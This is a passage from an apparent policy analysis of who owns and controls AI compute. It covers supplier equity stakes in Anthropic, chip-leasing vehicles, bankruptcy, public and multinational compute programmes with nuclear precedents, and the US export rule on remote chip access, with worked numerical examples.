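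Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, has invested about $18 billion in it and holds roughly 9 per cent, according to a Bloomberg report in the Hindustan Times. (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* puts the investment at $13 billion.) Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in mid-2026 (Fortune 2026), so a 9 per cent holding was worth about $87 billion. If Amazon broke a promise and Anthropic lost a fifth of its value, Amazon's holding would lose about $17 billion.

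A stake in the developer adds sF to what the supplier would lose by breaking its promise, where s is the supplier's share of the developer and F is the fall in the developer's value after a breach. Section three described a supplier whose future business with a developer was worth 19. It could gain 20 by breaking its promise: 5 from renting the machines to somebody else, and 15 from users who switched to its own chatbot. If F is 60, a 9 per cent stake puts another 5.4 at risk. The supplier would then lose 24.4 to gain 20, so it keeps its promise.

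Owning shares in a developer restrains a supplier less when the two are close rivals. If the supplier's chatbot were good enough to gain 30 from the switching users, the breach would bring in 35. To deter it, the stake would have to put at least 16 at risk, which would take about 27 per cent of the developer. Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12 per cent of Anthropic.

Microsoft's large shareholding in OpenAI did not lead it to put cloud customers ahead of its own products. It held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025, and three months later it said that its own products came first when chips were scarce. As far as anyone outside knows, it broke no promise to OpenAI by putting them first.

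Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own compute needs first. Lawyers routinely include such warnings in a prospectus, and Forlini describes no case of any of the three withholding compute from Anthropic.

The three suppliers have another reason for restraint, because they would lose commission if they deprived Anthropic of compute. Sales through their cloud platforms brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In 2025 the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar of such sales, according to a Reuters calculation in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). However, selling Anthropic's models also gives a supplier a second way to hurt the company, since it can promote a rival model to its customers as well as withhold machines.

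Staged financing can also secure the relationship. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion instalments, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Each side can expect further benefits until the last instalment, when the end-date problem described in section two returns.

Another weakness of shares as hostages is that their owner can sell them. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, a supplier could in principle sell its stake and then cut off the compute, although other investors would probably notice a large sale. Competition authorities might also object to these ties. If they forced a supplier to sell its stake to make the market more competitive, they would remove one of its reasons to keep serving the developer.

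### Chips that belong to a separate company

A cloud company that rents out chips may have a model of its own to favour, but a special-purpose vehicle that exists only to own chips and lease them out does not. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion for one such vehicle, which will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

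The lenders hold liens, which are legal claims on the equipment. First-lien lenders, who are lending about $43.5 billion, are paid from any sale before second-lien lenders. Broadcom guarantees the resale value up to the amount of the first-lien loans, according to the parties' announcement, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (Investing News Network).

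An earlier deal, from June, shows who bears the losses. According to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's reporting, the deal's roughly $35 billion of debt consists of $30 billion of senior debt, which Broadcom backs, and $4.5 billion of junior debt, which it does not. If Anthropic stops paying rent for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips. If the chips sold for $15 billion before any debt had been repaid, the senior lenders would receive all of it and Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion they were owed. The junior lenders would get nothing, which is presumably why they charge 8.5 per cent interest.

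The vehicle's owner, part of the investment firm Apollo, put in $800 million, about 2 per cent of the money. It legally owns the chips, but the lease gives Anthropic the use of them, and after a default the lenders have far more at stake than the owner.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from a supplier that wants the machines for its own models. The vehicle depends on rent from a single customer, so it has little reason to threaten that customer. The lenders also want the machines to keep earning. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) describes lenders who monitor performance in real time and can stop funding new purchases or demand early repayment if performance falls short.

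The guarantee leaves Broadcom exposed, however. According to a filing, Broadcom committed up to $29 billion in the June deal. It committed another $43.5 billion in October, so a single failure by Anthropic could cost it as much as $72.5 billion, less whatever the chips sold for. The ratings agency Moody's has warned that the risk grows if Broadcom does several such deals in quick succession.

Meta used a related structure for a data centre in Louisiana. Fortune (2025) reported that the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80 per cent of the project and Meta owns 20 per cent, but Meta operates the site and leases it. The lease runs for four years at a time. Meta also guarantees the site's value, so it may have to pay if it leaves and nobody else wants the building. Because leaving could be expensive for Meta, the guarantee helps attract $27 billion of long-term lending despite the short lease.

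### When a company fails

Ownership matters most when somebody cannot pay. The answers below follow American bankruptcy law because most of these deals are American. Other countries' rules differ.

If a developer that leases chips goes bankrupt, the owner can't immediately take them back, because an automatic court order bars creditors from seizing property while the company reorganises. The developer can keep the lease if it makes up the missed payments and shows that it can meet future ones. Otherwise it gives up the lease and returns the machines, which the owner can sell or lease to someone else. So a developer with a promising business may keep running its models through a bankruptcy, but one without money will lose the machines after a delay.

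The customer's position is less certain if the owner of the machines goes bankrupt, because a bankrupt company can stop performing a contract that costs it too much. In *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019), the Supreme Court gave the example of a law firm that leases a photocopier. If the dealer goes bankrupt and abandons the lease, the firm may keep the copier as long as it pays, but the dealer no longer has to service it.

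A developer with whole machines in a building it controls could argue that it resembles the law firm. An ordinary cloud customer possesses no machines. If the bankrupt provider stops the service, the customer can claim damages, but lenders with liens are paid first and the customer may recover very little.

Lenders will usually want good customers to stay. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion in March 2026 through a subsidiary that holds the equipment, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) notes that the loan depends on long-term customer contracts. The loan is also non-recourse, according to Converge Digest, so lenders can claim the subsidiary's assets but not the rest of CoreWeave's. Since chips lose value quickly, the customers' payments may be worth more to the lenders than the chips.

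An evaluator that runs its tests on free credits pays nothing for computing time, so a lender that took over the machines would have a strong reason to end the credits and sell the time. To protect itself, the evaluator can ask the lender, before any trouble starts, to sign a promise not to disturb its use of the machines. Property lenders often make this promise to tenants, though usually to those who pay rent.

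Safety conditions may not survive a bankruptcy sale. A supplier might agree to reserve a tenth of a cluster for independent tests and to let auditors inspect its records. If the supplier goes bankrupt and a buyer takes over that contract, the buyer normally has to accept all of it, including the audits. But if the supplier abandons the contract and the court lets it sell the machines free of other claims, the buyer gets the machines without those obligations. The evaluator is left with a claim for damages, and it would struggle to prove what a missed safety test was worth. Obligations under public law are more likely to survive a sale. Export rules, for instance, still apply to whoever buys the chips.

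The lenders could agree from the outset to sell the machines only to buyers who accept the conditions. But if the machines would fetch 60 in an open auction and 50 from buyers willing to admit auditors, the lenders would recover 10 less after a default, so they would lend less or charge more. Somebody who values the conditions, such as a public funder, might have to pay the difference.

When a developer fails, its models are harder to deal with than its chips. The chips' owner has no right to the weights stored on them, and someone has to erase every copy before the machines change hands. But the developer's creditors may want to sell the weights, which are possibly its most valuable asset. At Anthropic, one special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust will choose most of the directors. Neither these arrangements, which govern the company, nor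 a voluntary safety policy would bind a buyer who acquired only the model. There is no sign that Anthropic is close to such a sale, but a court that had to approve one would mainly protect the creditors' interests.

### Control and safe use

Ownership determines who controls a data centre, so it protects owners from being shut out of a facility they have invested in. It does not give them a reason to consider people outside the deal. If a training run is worth 100 to a developer and exposes others to expected losses of 300, a developer that considers only its own gains and losses will go ahead.

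Liability can change that calculation by making the developer pay for the harm. It works only if the developer has enough assets to pay with, and leased machines aren't among them because they belong to somebody else. Anthropic could pay a great deal from its cash, but a smaller developer that leased everything might have almost nothing for victims to claim.

Owning the machines also removes a possible check on a developer. A cloud company can monitor its customers and cut them off, as Heim and colleagues suggest. A developer that moves to its own data centre escapes both hold-up and this supervision. Its outside shareholders may not replace the check. Amazon, for example, has no votes at Anthropic and no seat on its board.

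Musk claimed a right to take back SpaceX's compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. No cloud company could use such a right against Grok when Grok runs on SpaceX's own machines, whether or not Anthropic's contract contains one.

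## Can infrastructure be owned publicly or jointly?

A developer that owns its data centre has little financial reason to consider people it does no business with, but a public owner answers to some of those people. A public owner could reserve machines for safety tests that no company would pay for, or refuse to run a project that would profit the developer but endanger everyone else. Several governments now have compute programmes, although they often buy or borrow time on machines they don't own.

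### Four public programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a pilot that gave researchers and teachers time on supercomputers and commercial clouds. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the first machines together matched about 5,000 H100 chips. But 87.5 per cent of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024. Without Summit, the remaining machines would match only about 625 H100s.

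The pilot has since added other resources, some of them donated. According to the NSF, the US science agency that coordinates the programme, the cloud company Voltage Park gave a million hours on H100 chips. That equals about 114 chips running for a year.

In September 2026 the NSF moved to turn the NAIRR pilot into a lasting programme, with $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) explains that the centre will run a national portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. The NSF is also funding staff for regional hubs, but the hubs must raise money for their own hardware. NAIRR's size therefore depends on what its partners, more than 25 of them private, continue to provide.

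NAIRR is open to academic and non-profit organisations of any size, according to *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). The pilot's first call for projects prioritised safe and trustworthy AI, including testing and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists safety as one of five focus areas, alongside subjects such as cancer treatment and agriculture. The NSF counts more than 800 projects in the pilot but does not give a separate figure for safety projects.

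California's planned public cloud, CalCompute, has a clearer safety purpose but does not have any machines yet. The California State Assembly describes it as supporting AI research and safety testing. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* requires a consortium to submit a design by 1 January 2027. The state would fully own the platform, but the plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The legislature had not done so by May 2026, according to California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the project.

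Britain already has public supercomputers. The government's AI Research Resource gives researchers and companies access to Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and Zenith in Cambridge. The government plans to spend more than £1 billion to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

A small project can get up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, according to UKRI, the national research funder. That is enough to run four or five chips continuously. The UK government's *AI open access call* offers a single project up to 1.4 million chip-hours, enough to run 160 chips for a year. ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* lists the call's priority areas, which include nuclear fusion and medical research but not AI safety. The government's own testing body has a separate route, because ministers promised it priority access to the national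 machines when they set it up in 2023.

The European Union has the largest plan. Private consortia are to build and run seven "AI gigafactories", each costing at least €4–5 billion, according to *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body. The EU will pay for up to 17 per cent of each site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match that contribution. Only €1 billion of EU money is committed, and up to €4 billion more depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

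*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the law behind the scheme, lets EuroHPC JU either own part of the equipment or buy guaranteed time on it. The tender is for guaranteed time, at an agreed price over a period such as five years. As with take-or-pay, the promise of payment helps the consortium to finance the building. But the public bodies will be customers, so if a consortium goes bankrupt, they may have little more than a contractual claim.

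Public bodies and small companies doing innovative work will be among those who can use the EU's share for free. The law also lets EuroHPC JU's governing board write special access rules for strategic and security projects, which might cover safety tests, but it doesn't reserve computing time for those tests. An evaluator that needs thousands of chips at once can't count on getting them, because the consortium only has to provide blocks that large on a "best-efforts" basis.

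The scheme does more against diversion, because each gigafactory must screen the final users of all its capacity, including capacity it has sold to a large cloud company.

Progress has been slow, although the Commission received 77 proposals when it had expected four or five, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Eighteen governments have since promised about €3 billion in total, while the Dutch government said its budget had no room for the commitment (Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*). The deadline for bids to build the larger sites has moved to 30 December 2026 (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). The deadline for the smaller sites is 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence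 Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

| Facility | Computing power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, first machines | About 5,000 H100s | Summit, the largest, was due to close in 2024 |
| JUPITER, the EU's benchmark public machine | About 24,000 H100s | Running |
| One large gigafactory | At least 40,000 H100s at first, 100,000 later | No winner chosen |
| All seven gigafactories, first phase | At least 220,000 H100s | No winners chosen |
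| SpaceX's Colossus 1 | More than 220,000 chips of several types | Running, rented to Anthropic |

The first phase of the whole European programme would therefore be about the size of one existing private data centre, and public bodies would pay for at most about a third of it. That is too little to compete with the leading developers. It could still support a lot of safety testing, which usually takes much less compute than training, provided the developers gave testers access to their models.

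### Nuclear precedents

Governments could pool their money to build something larger, but they would then have to rely on one another's promises. A customer can sue a cloud company that breaks a contract, but an international court can usually hear a case against a state only if that state has agreed to it, and the court has no officers to enforce its judgment. The longest record of governments dealing with this problem is in nuclear energy.

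In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the first and most ambitious plan to the United Nations, an American proposal for an international authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity. An earlier report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had argued that inspectors would struggle to tell whether a national plant was making reactor fuel or bomb material, since the same equipment can make both. If only the authority could run such plants, inspectors would just have to find any plant it did not run.

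The Acheson–Lilienthal report also proposed spreading the plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. The same idea can apply to a compute pool. Suppose five states pay equally for machines worth 200 and put them all in one country. The host could seize 160 worth of its partners' property. If the partnership is worth 10 a year to the host and δ is 0.9, the host would lose only 90 in future benefits, so it would gain by seizing the machines.

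If the states divide the machines equally between two hosts, each host will have machines worth 80 in its territory that belong to its partners. A host that seized them would lose its own share of the machines in the other country, worth 20. Its net gain would be 60, less than the 90 it would lose, so it has no reason to seize them. However, two sites would cost more to run than one.

The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on when to ban the bomb or whether states could veto punishments. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. Baruch also insisted that no state could veto the punishment of a violator, but the Soviet Union expected other countries to outvote it and would not give up its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested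 in 1949. A plan for joint ownership of advanced AI would probably raise the same question of whether the leading country must hand over its systems before the others stop building theirs.

Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded by six countries in 1957, adopted a weaker kind of ownership. Its treaty makes the community the legal owner of special fissile materials, such as enriched uranium, that are subject to its inspections. But companies that properly hold these materials have an unlimited right to use them, and materials for military purposes are exempt. Euratom controls the materials mainly through inspections and penalties. The European Commission can put a company under outside administration for up to four months, as it did with a German fuel maker in 1990, or withdraw its materials. A similar treaty could give an international body title to AI chips, but this would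 achieve little unless the body could also inspect the chips and cut off users' access to them.

Urenco combines an ordinary company with government control. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together using centrifuges. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and must agree unanimously on matters such as exports of the technology. This prevents any government from being outvoted, but it also lets one government delay decisions the other two support, as when Dutch objections delayed a contract to supply Brazil in the late 1970s.

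The company has plants in all three countries, so no single host could stop all its production. The supplier later delivered centrifuges of this type to plants in France and the United States as "black boxes", which the plants could use without learning how to make them. By then, A.Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, had already taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. A pool that stored model weights would face the same risk of theft, and a thief could copy the weights much faster than Pakistan could build centrifuges.

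Iran's experience with Eurodif shows how little a minority share can be worth. Eurodif was a French-led company that built a uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin, in southern France. In 1975 Iran took 40 per cent of a second company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10 per cent. It also lent $1 billion for the plant and expected to be able to buy a tenth of the output.

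After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned most of its nuclear programme and stopped its payments. Eurodif asked the French courts to freeze the money France owed Iran under the loan. In 1984 France's highest civil court held that a state's immunity did not necessarily protect assets tied to the commercial deal in dispute. Iran later asked for enriched uranium but never received any. Under a 1991 settlement, France repaid the loan with interest and Iran kept its shares.

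Iran had broken its own commitments, so the host was not solely at fault. But French interests controlled both companies and the plant was in France, so Iran had no remaining control when relations broke down. A state that joins an AI facility to secure its own access should ask for more than shares, for example that some of the machines be on its own territory.

### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has operated under a treaty since 1954. Members contribute according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council, which takes most decisions by simple majority. A member loses its vote if it leaves or falls too far behind with its payments, and a departing member can't take the machines with it. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the work continued in the meantime.

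Under an agreement with CERN, Switzerland has promised that its officials will not enter the laboratory without permission and that the state will not seize its property. Switzerland has little reason to break this promise, because CERN publishes its results and a seized particle accelerator would be of limited use once the physicists had left. The weights of a leading AI model would be far more tempting, because a host government could copy them and use them without its partners.

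An AI laboratory would also be much more expensive than CERN. CERN's members contribute well over a billion Swiss francs a year. At that rate, they would take roughly two decades to pay for OpenAI's $32 billion site in Abilene.

### Applying the precedents to AI

The EU's rules allow a gigafactory to have sites in more than one country, which is the closest option now available to a multinational compute pool. ECO reports that Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain. Each host country would have its own operating company, and one site would need at least 75,000 H100-equivalents at full scale. The sites are therefore likely to be unequal, which would leave the smaller partner with less protection than in the example of two equal hosts.

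EU membership makes up for some of this. The contract for each gigafactory must give the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes, and member states are used to obeying that court. A pool that included the United States or China would have no comparable court.

A body representing the Commission and the governments that fund a gigafactory would have to approve any change in its ultimate control or purpose, and any move of critical assets outside the EU. The Council of the European Union left this body's working arrangements to the contract, so partners should agree on voting rules before they build. If an upgrade would cost 70 and bring benefits of 100, a state with a veto could demand nearly all of the net gain of 30 in return for its consent. The partners could require unanimity for changes of purpose and for exports of models, as Urenco does for its technology, but let a majority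 approve the replacement of old chips.

The partners would get compute in proportion to what they paid. This makes sense for commercial users, since a state that contributes nothing gets no time. It works less well for safety tests, because a test benefits every country where people use the model, whoever paid for it. The partners could instead pay for tests from a separate fund, with contributions based on national income, as CERN's are, and buy the rest of their time individually.

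Joint owners would also have to decide what a departing member loses. A member that could take its share of the chips might threaten to leave to get better terms, but cautious governments might not join if leaving meant losing everything. Under EU rules, when EuroHPC JU transfers its share of jointly owned equipment to the consortium, the EU receives the remaining value as computing time. As a compromise, a departing state could receive its share this way over several years. Nobody could make it return the knowledge its engineers had gained or any model weights they had copied.

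None of these rules would protect the supply of new chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia obtain hardware, but a change in American export rules could still stop deliveries.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a bolder proposal, closer to the Baruch Plan, for a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Inspection would be simpler, as under the Baruch Plan, because any large training run outside the consortium would be a violation. But the leading companies and countries would have to give up their advantage, and they have more to lose by doing so as AI becomes more powerful.

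Such a consortium might follow Urenco's example by letting members use its models over a secure connection without holding the weights. It could also divide its sites among several hosts, but this would protect members' access better than their secrets. Each site that runs a complete model needs the weights, and a host with physical control of the machines might find a way to copy them.

### Interference, ageing chips and concentrated power

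A government that funds a facility can also cut its funding. For 2027 the White House requested about $4 billion for the NSF, less than half the $8.75 billion that Congress approved for 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress had rejected a similar cut the year before. Legislators can therefore protect a programme from the executive, but an evaluator that relies on yearly votes can't be sure it will have machines for the next five years. Ministers might also discourage tests that would embarrass a company they favour. Funding from several governments would reduce both risks, if none of them could block the budget alone.

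Public bodies may also be too slow for chips that become outdated within a few years. The EU once expected to choose its gigafactory sites by the end of 2025 and now expects to do so in early 2027. Its tender avoids committing to old hardware, because it rewards bidders for using the latest chips and uses the H100 only as a unit of measurement. Governments could own the longer-lived parts, such as buildings and power connections, and rent the chips.

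Some potential bidders doubt that enough companies want to rent gigafactories for training, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's interviews. If the bidders are right, public bodies may struggle to use all the computing time they have bought. They could offer some of it to safety testers at little extra cost.

The objection about power is harder to answer. A government that owned the machines, chose their users and regulated private developers could favour its allies or build systems for surveillance. A worldwide consortium with a monopoly would have even more power, and nobody outside it could build a competing system if it made a serious mistake. Supporters can reply that a few companies already hold much of this power and answer mainly to their shareholders. Joint control by several governments might be an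 improvement, but only if they kept checking one another.

The objection is weaker for a pool that only tests models. It would not need to train a leading model, and it could delete a developer's weights after each test. It would also be easier to start, because developers and governments could join without giving up their own systems.

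## What can regulators enforce, and what binds the regulators?

A government can influence what happens inside a data centre it does not own by passing laws that apply to every owner and customer, including those that would never accept the same terms in a contract. But it can also change those laws, or stop enforcing them, after companies have spent billions in reliance on them.

### Four roles for compute providers

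Chips are easier to control than data or ideas, which are easy to copy and hard to count. An inspector can count chips, and their owner can refuse to let somebody use them. Few companies run enough chips to train the most advanced models, so a regulator would have only a few companies to deal with. Some of the four roles that Heim and colleagues propose for these companies (see section one) are much easier to perform than others.

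| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Guards buildings and networks, and keeps customers' work separate | Adequate against opportunistic thieves, but not against persistent experts with plenty of money |
| Keeping records | Stores who used how much compute, and when | Highly feasible, because providers already collect most of this |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is, and whether a job is of the declared type and size | Probably feasible for identity and large jobs, but not for the code and data inside them |
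| Enforcing | Refuses, slows or ends a customer's access | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for a single model |

If a law required developers to notify the government before any very large training run, a cloud provider could ask for proof of notification before supplying the machines, and then compare the compute used with the amount declared. If the model later caused harm, investigators could use the provider's records to trace who had trained it. A developer might try to avoid these checks by splitting the run among several providers, so Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a common format that lets a regulator add up the compute.

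They also want to separate verification from enforcement. A provider that finds a violation might report it and let the regulator choose the penalty. This separation matters most when the provider sells a model that competes with the customer's. If that provider could both accuse the customer and cut off its service, it would have the same opportunity for abuse as SpaceX would under Musk's condition about harm to humanity.

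Most of this depends on knowing who the customer is. A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to establish who its customers are and who controls them. The US Commerce Department proposed one for cloud companies in January 2024. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), American providers would have had to identify the real owner behind every account and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

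The proposal relied partly on an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Almost two years later, the department introduced customer checks under export law instead.

### The American rule on remote access

Since 2023 Chinese companies have been unable to buy the most advanced American chips legally, but they appeared free to rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, served Chinese customers from the region, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

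The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, responded with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 19 November 2026 and took effect the same day. Its central provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS is accepting comments until January and may still revise the rule.

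The rule serves national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule limits who can obtain computing power but does not address whether they use it safely.

A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to some data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the seller knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

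To find a chip's total processing performance, BIS multiplies its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The threshold is 12 million, so a data centre crosses it when it provides 758 H100s. National Law Review calculates that five of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks would also be enough. SpaceX's Colossus 1 has nearly 300 times as many chips as the threshold allows.

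BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, meaning separate sites that share work as a single pool. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the link can be digital, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips across several buildings on one network.

The seller must also obtain the data centre's records of who its customers are and who directly or indirectly controls them, and be able to show those records to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

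### One data centre under the rule

In a hypothetical case, a Norwegian company called Nordlys has 2,000 H100s at one site and 1,000 at another, and its network moves work between them. Lantern, a games studio registered in Singapore with its ultimate parent in Shanghai, rents 500 chips at the first site and 300 at the second to train a model that draws scenery.

The 500 chips count as 7.9 million units and the 300 as 4.7 million. Each figure is below the threshold, but the sites are linked, so Nordlys is providing Lantern with about 12.7 million.

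Nordlys now orders ten new racks for a group of Norwegian hospitals. The seller asks who uses the existing machines and learns about Lantern. The rule's wording requires the seller to get a licence because the new racks are going to a data centre that already exceeds the threshold, even though Lantern will never use them. BIS will consider the application case by case.

Nordlys has a more urgent problem with the chips it already owns. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), data centres in this position must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Those that miss the deadline risk restrictions on future chip purchases. Nordlys could instead take back 43 of Lantern's 800 chips, leaving 757, just below the threshold.

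It would then have to watch for growth, because if Lantern later wanted more chips, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer that needed permission, even though the chips had not moved. Anyone who sells chips to Nordlys without a licence must warn Nordlys of this in writing.

Small changes to the example lead to different results.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The two sites do not share work | BIS counts each separately, so the new control does not apply |
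| A French firm rents the chips to train a model for the Shanghai company | The capacity still counts, if the seller knows about the arrangement |
| Lantern uses the chips only to recommend games to shoppers | The new control does not apply, but the seller must report the arrangement to BIS |
| Lantern rents 400 of the 700 chips at a small, separate site | An older control applies, because Lantern uses more than half of the capacity |
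| The sites are in Malaysia | New chips need a licence whoever the customers are |
| The sites are in Texas | The rule does not apply |

The exemption for recommendations is uncertain because BIS's introduction to the rule seems to require a licence for them after 90 days, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The law firms also describe the count differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access all covered companies receive, whereas Katten advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. A cautious operator with several Chinese customers would add their totals together.

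Malaysia is one of five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, along with Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need this licence if the exporter reports to BIS monthly. The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, from which BIS exempts approved buyers.

### Using the same tools for safety

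The rule would cover Lantern, which makes scenery for games, but not a Californian developer that trained a dangerous model on 100,000 chips in Texas. A safety rule would have to apply to customers of any nationality, include domestic data centres, and be triggered by the kind of work that creates the danger.

It would also have to measure compute differently. The American threshold limits how fast a customer can calculate, but what a model can do depends more on the total amount of calculation in its training. A safety rule based on chip numbers alone would treat a month's rental the same as a year's. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (a danger on the scale of society) if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent of their top speed, which is fairly typical of large training runs, 758 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform that many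 operations, and 5,000 would take about two months.

Most of the other tools would transfer well. Counting linked sites together would help detect a training run that a developer had split between buildings. Looking through to the final user would catch a developer that rented through a reseller. The presumption against silent data centres would give operators a reason to keep good records. The 90-day transition could give existing customers time to arrange tests or improve their security.

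BIS can usually find out where a company has its headquarters, but the licensing decision would be harder because experts may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to train. A simpler rule would require the developer only to have notified the regulator and completed specified tests, and the cloud company could check for a receipt.

### European and British powers

Several EU laws affect data centres, each covering a different part of the work. Heim and colleagues mention a rule that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use. Five of the racks described in section one would draw about that much, so European authorities already collect information on sites near the American threshold. They learn how much electricity a site uses, but not who its customers are or what those customers train.

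The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and to give authorities an early warning of serious incidents within 24 hours. The AI Act puts its main duties on developers. Those whose models have systemic risk must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither law requires a cloud company to find out whether a customer is training such a model. The EU's AI gigafactories will have to screen their final users, but only because the tender for public money requires it.

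Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It declared data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in 2024, which gives them government help in an emergency but created no new legal duties. Existing regulations cover the security of larger cloud services, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, covers data centres of 1 megawatt or more. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can also block a takeover or attach conditions to it. They could therefore more easily stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a data centre than stop an existing owner from renting it to a reckless developer.

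Of the four roles, European and British law is strongest on security, and the American rule is strongest on checking customers. An authority that wanted to oversee large training runs would need both kinds of rule and the right to test the models.

### What rules about data centres can miss

Customers can move to avoid a rule, and the growth of data centres in Southeast Asia shows how quickly a market can develop just beyond a rule's reach. Heim and colleagues expect AI developers to move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. The United States can enforce rules on its chips abroad because it can threaten to stop supplying more of them, but Britain makes few of the chips and cannot make that threat. Even American influence would weaken if customers switched to Chinese chips, as Nvidia and AMD warned when they opposed an earlier rule.

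A customer can also divide its work among providers. If Lantern rented 700 chips from each of three unrelated companies, it would have 2,100 in all, but none of the three would exceed the threshold unless their sites worked as a single pool. Lantern might have trouble training one large model this way, but it could easily train several smaller ones.

Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to developers that use their own compute, so that none could escape them by calling the use internal. But SpaceX would then be verifying itself, and a company is unlikely to cut off its own most valuable project. A regulator would have to send inspectors or require an independent auditor.

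Inspection is also weak where outside providers exist. BIS relies on sellers to collect records from data centres, which collect them from customers. A customer can hide its owner behind a chain of companies. Bills in the US Senate would have the government track chips directly. Until it does, enforcement depends largely on what happens to the violators BIS finds.

In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for sending $126 million of machinery to China without a licence. The law caps the penalty in such cases at twice the transaction's value. A chip seller with a gross margin of 75 per cent would make $75 on an illegal sale of $100 and face a maximum penalty of $200. That penalty would deter the seller only if the chance of having to pay it were above 37.5 per cent (75/200).

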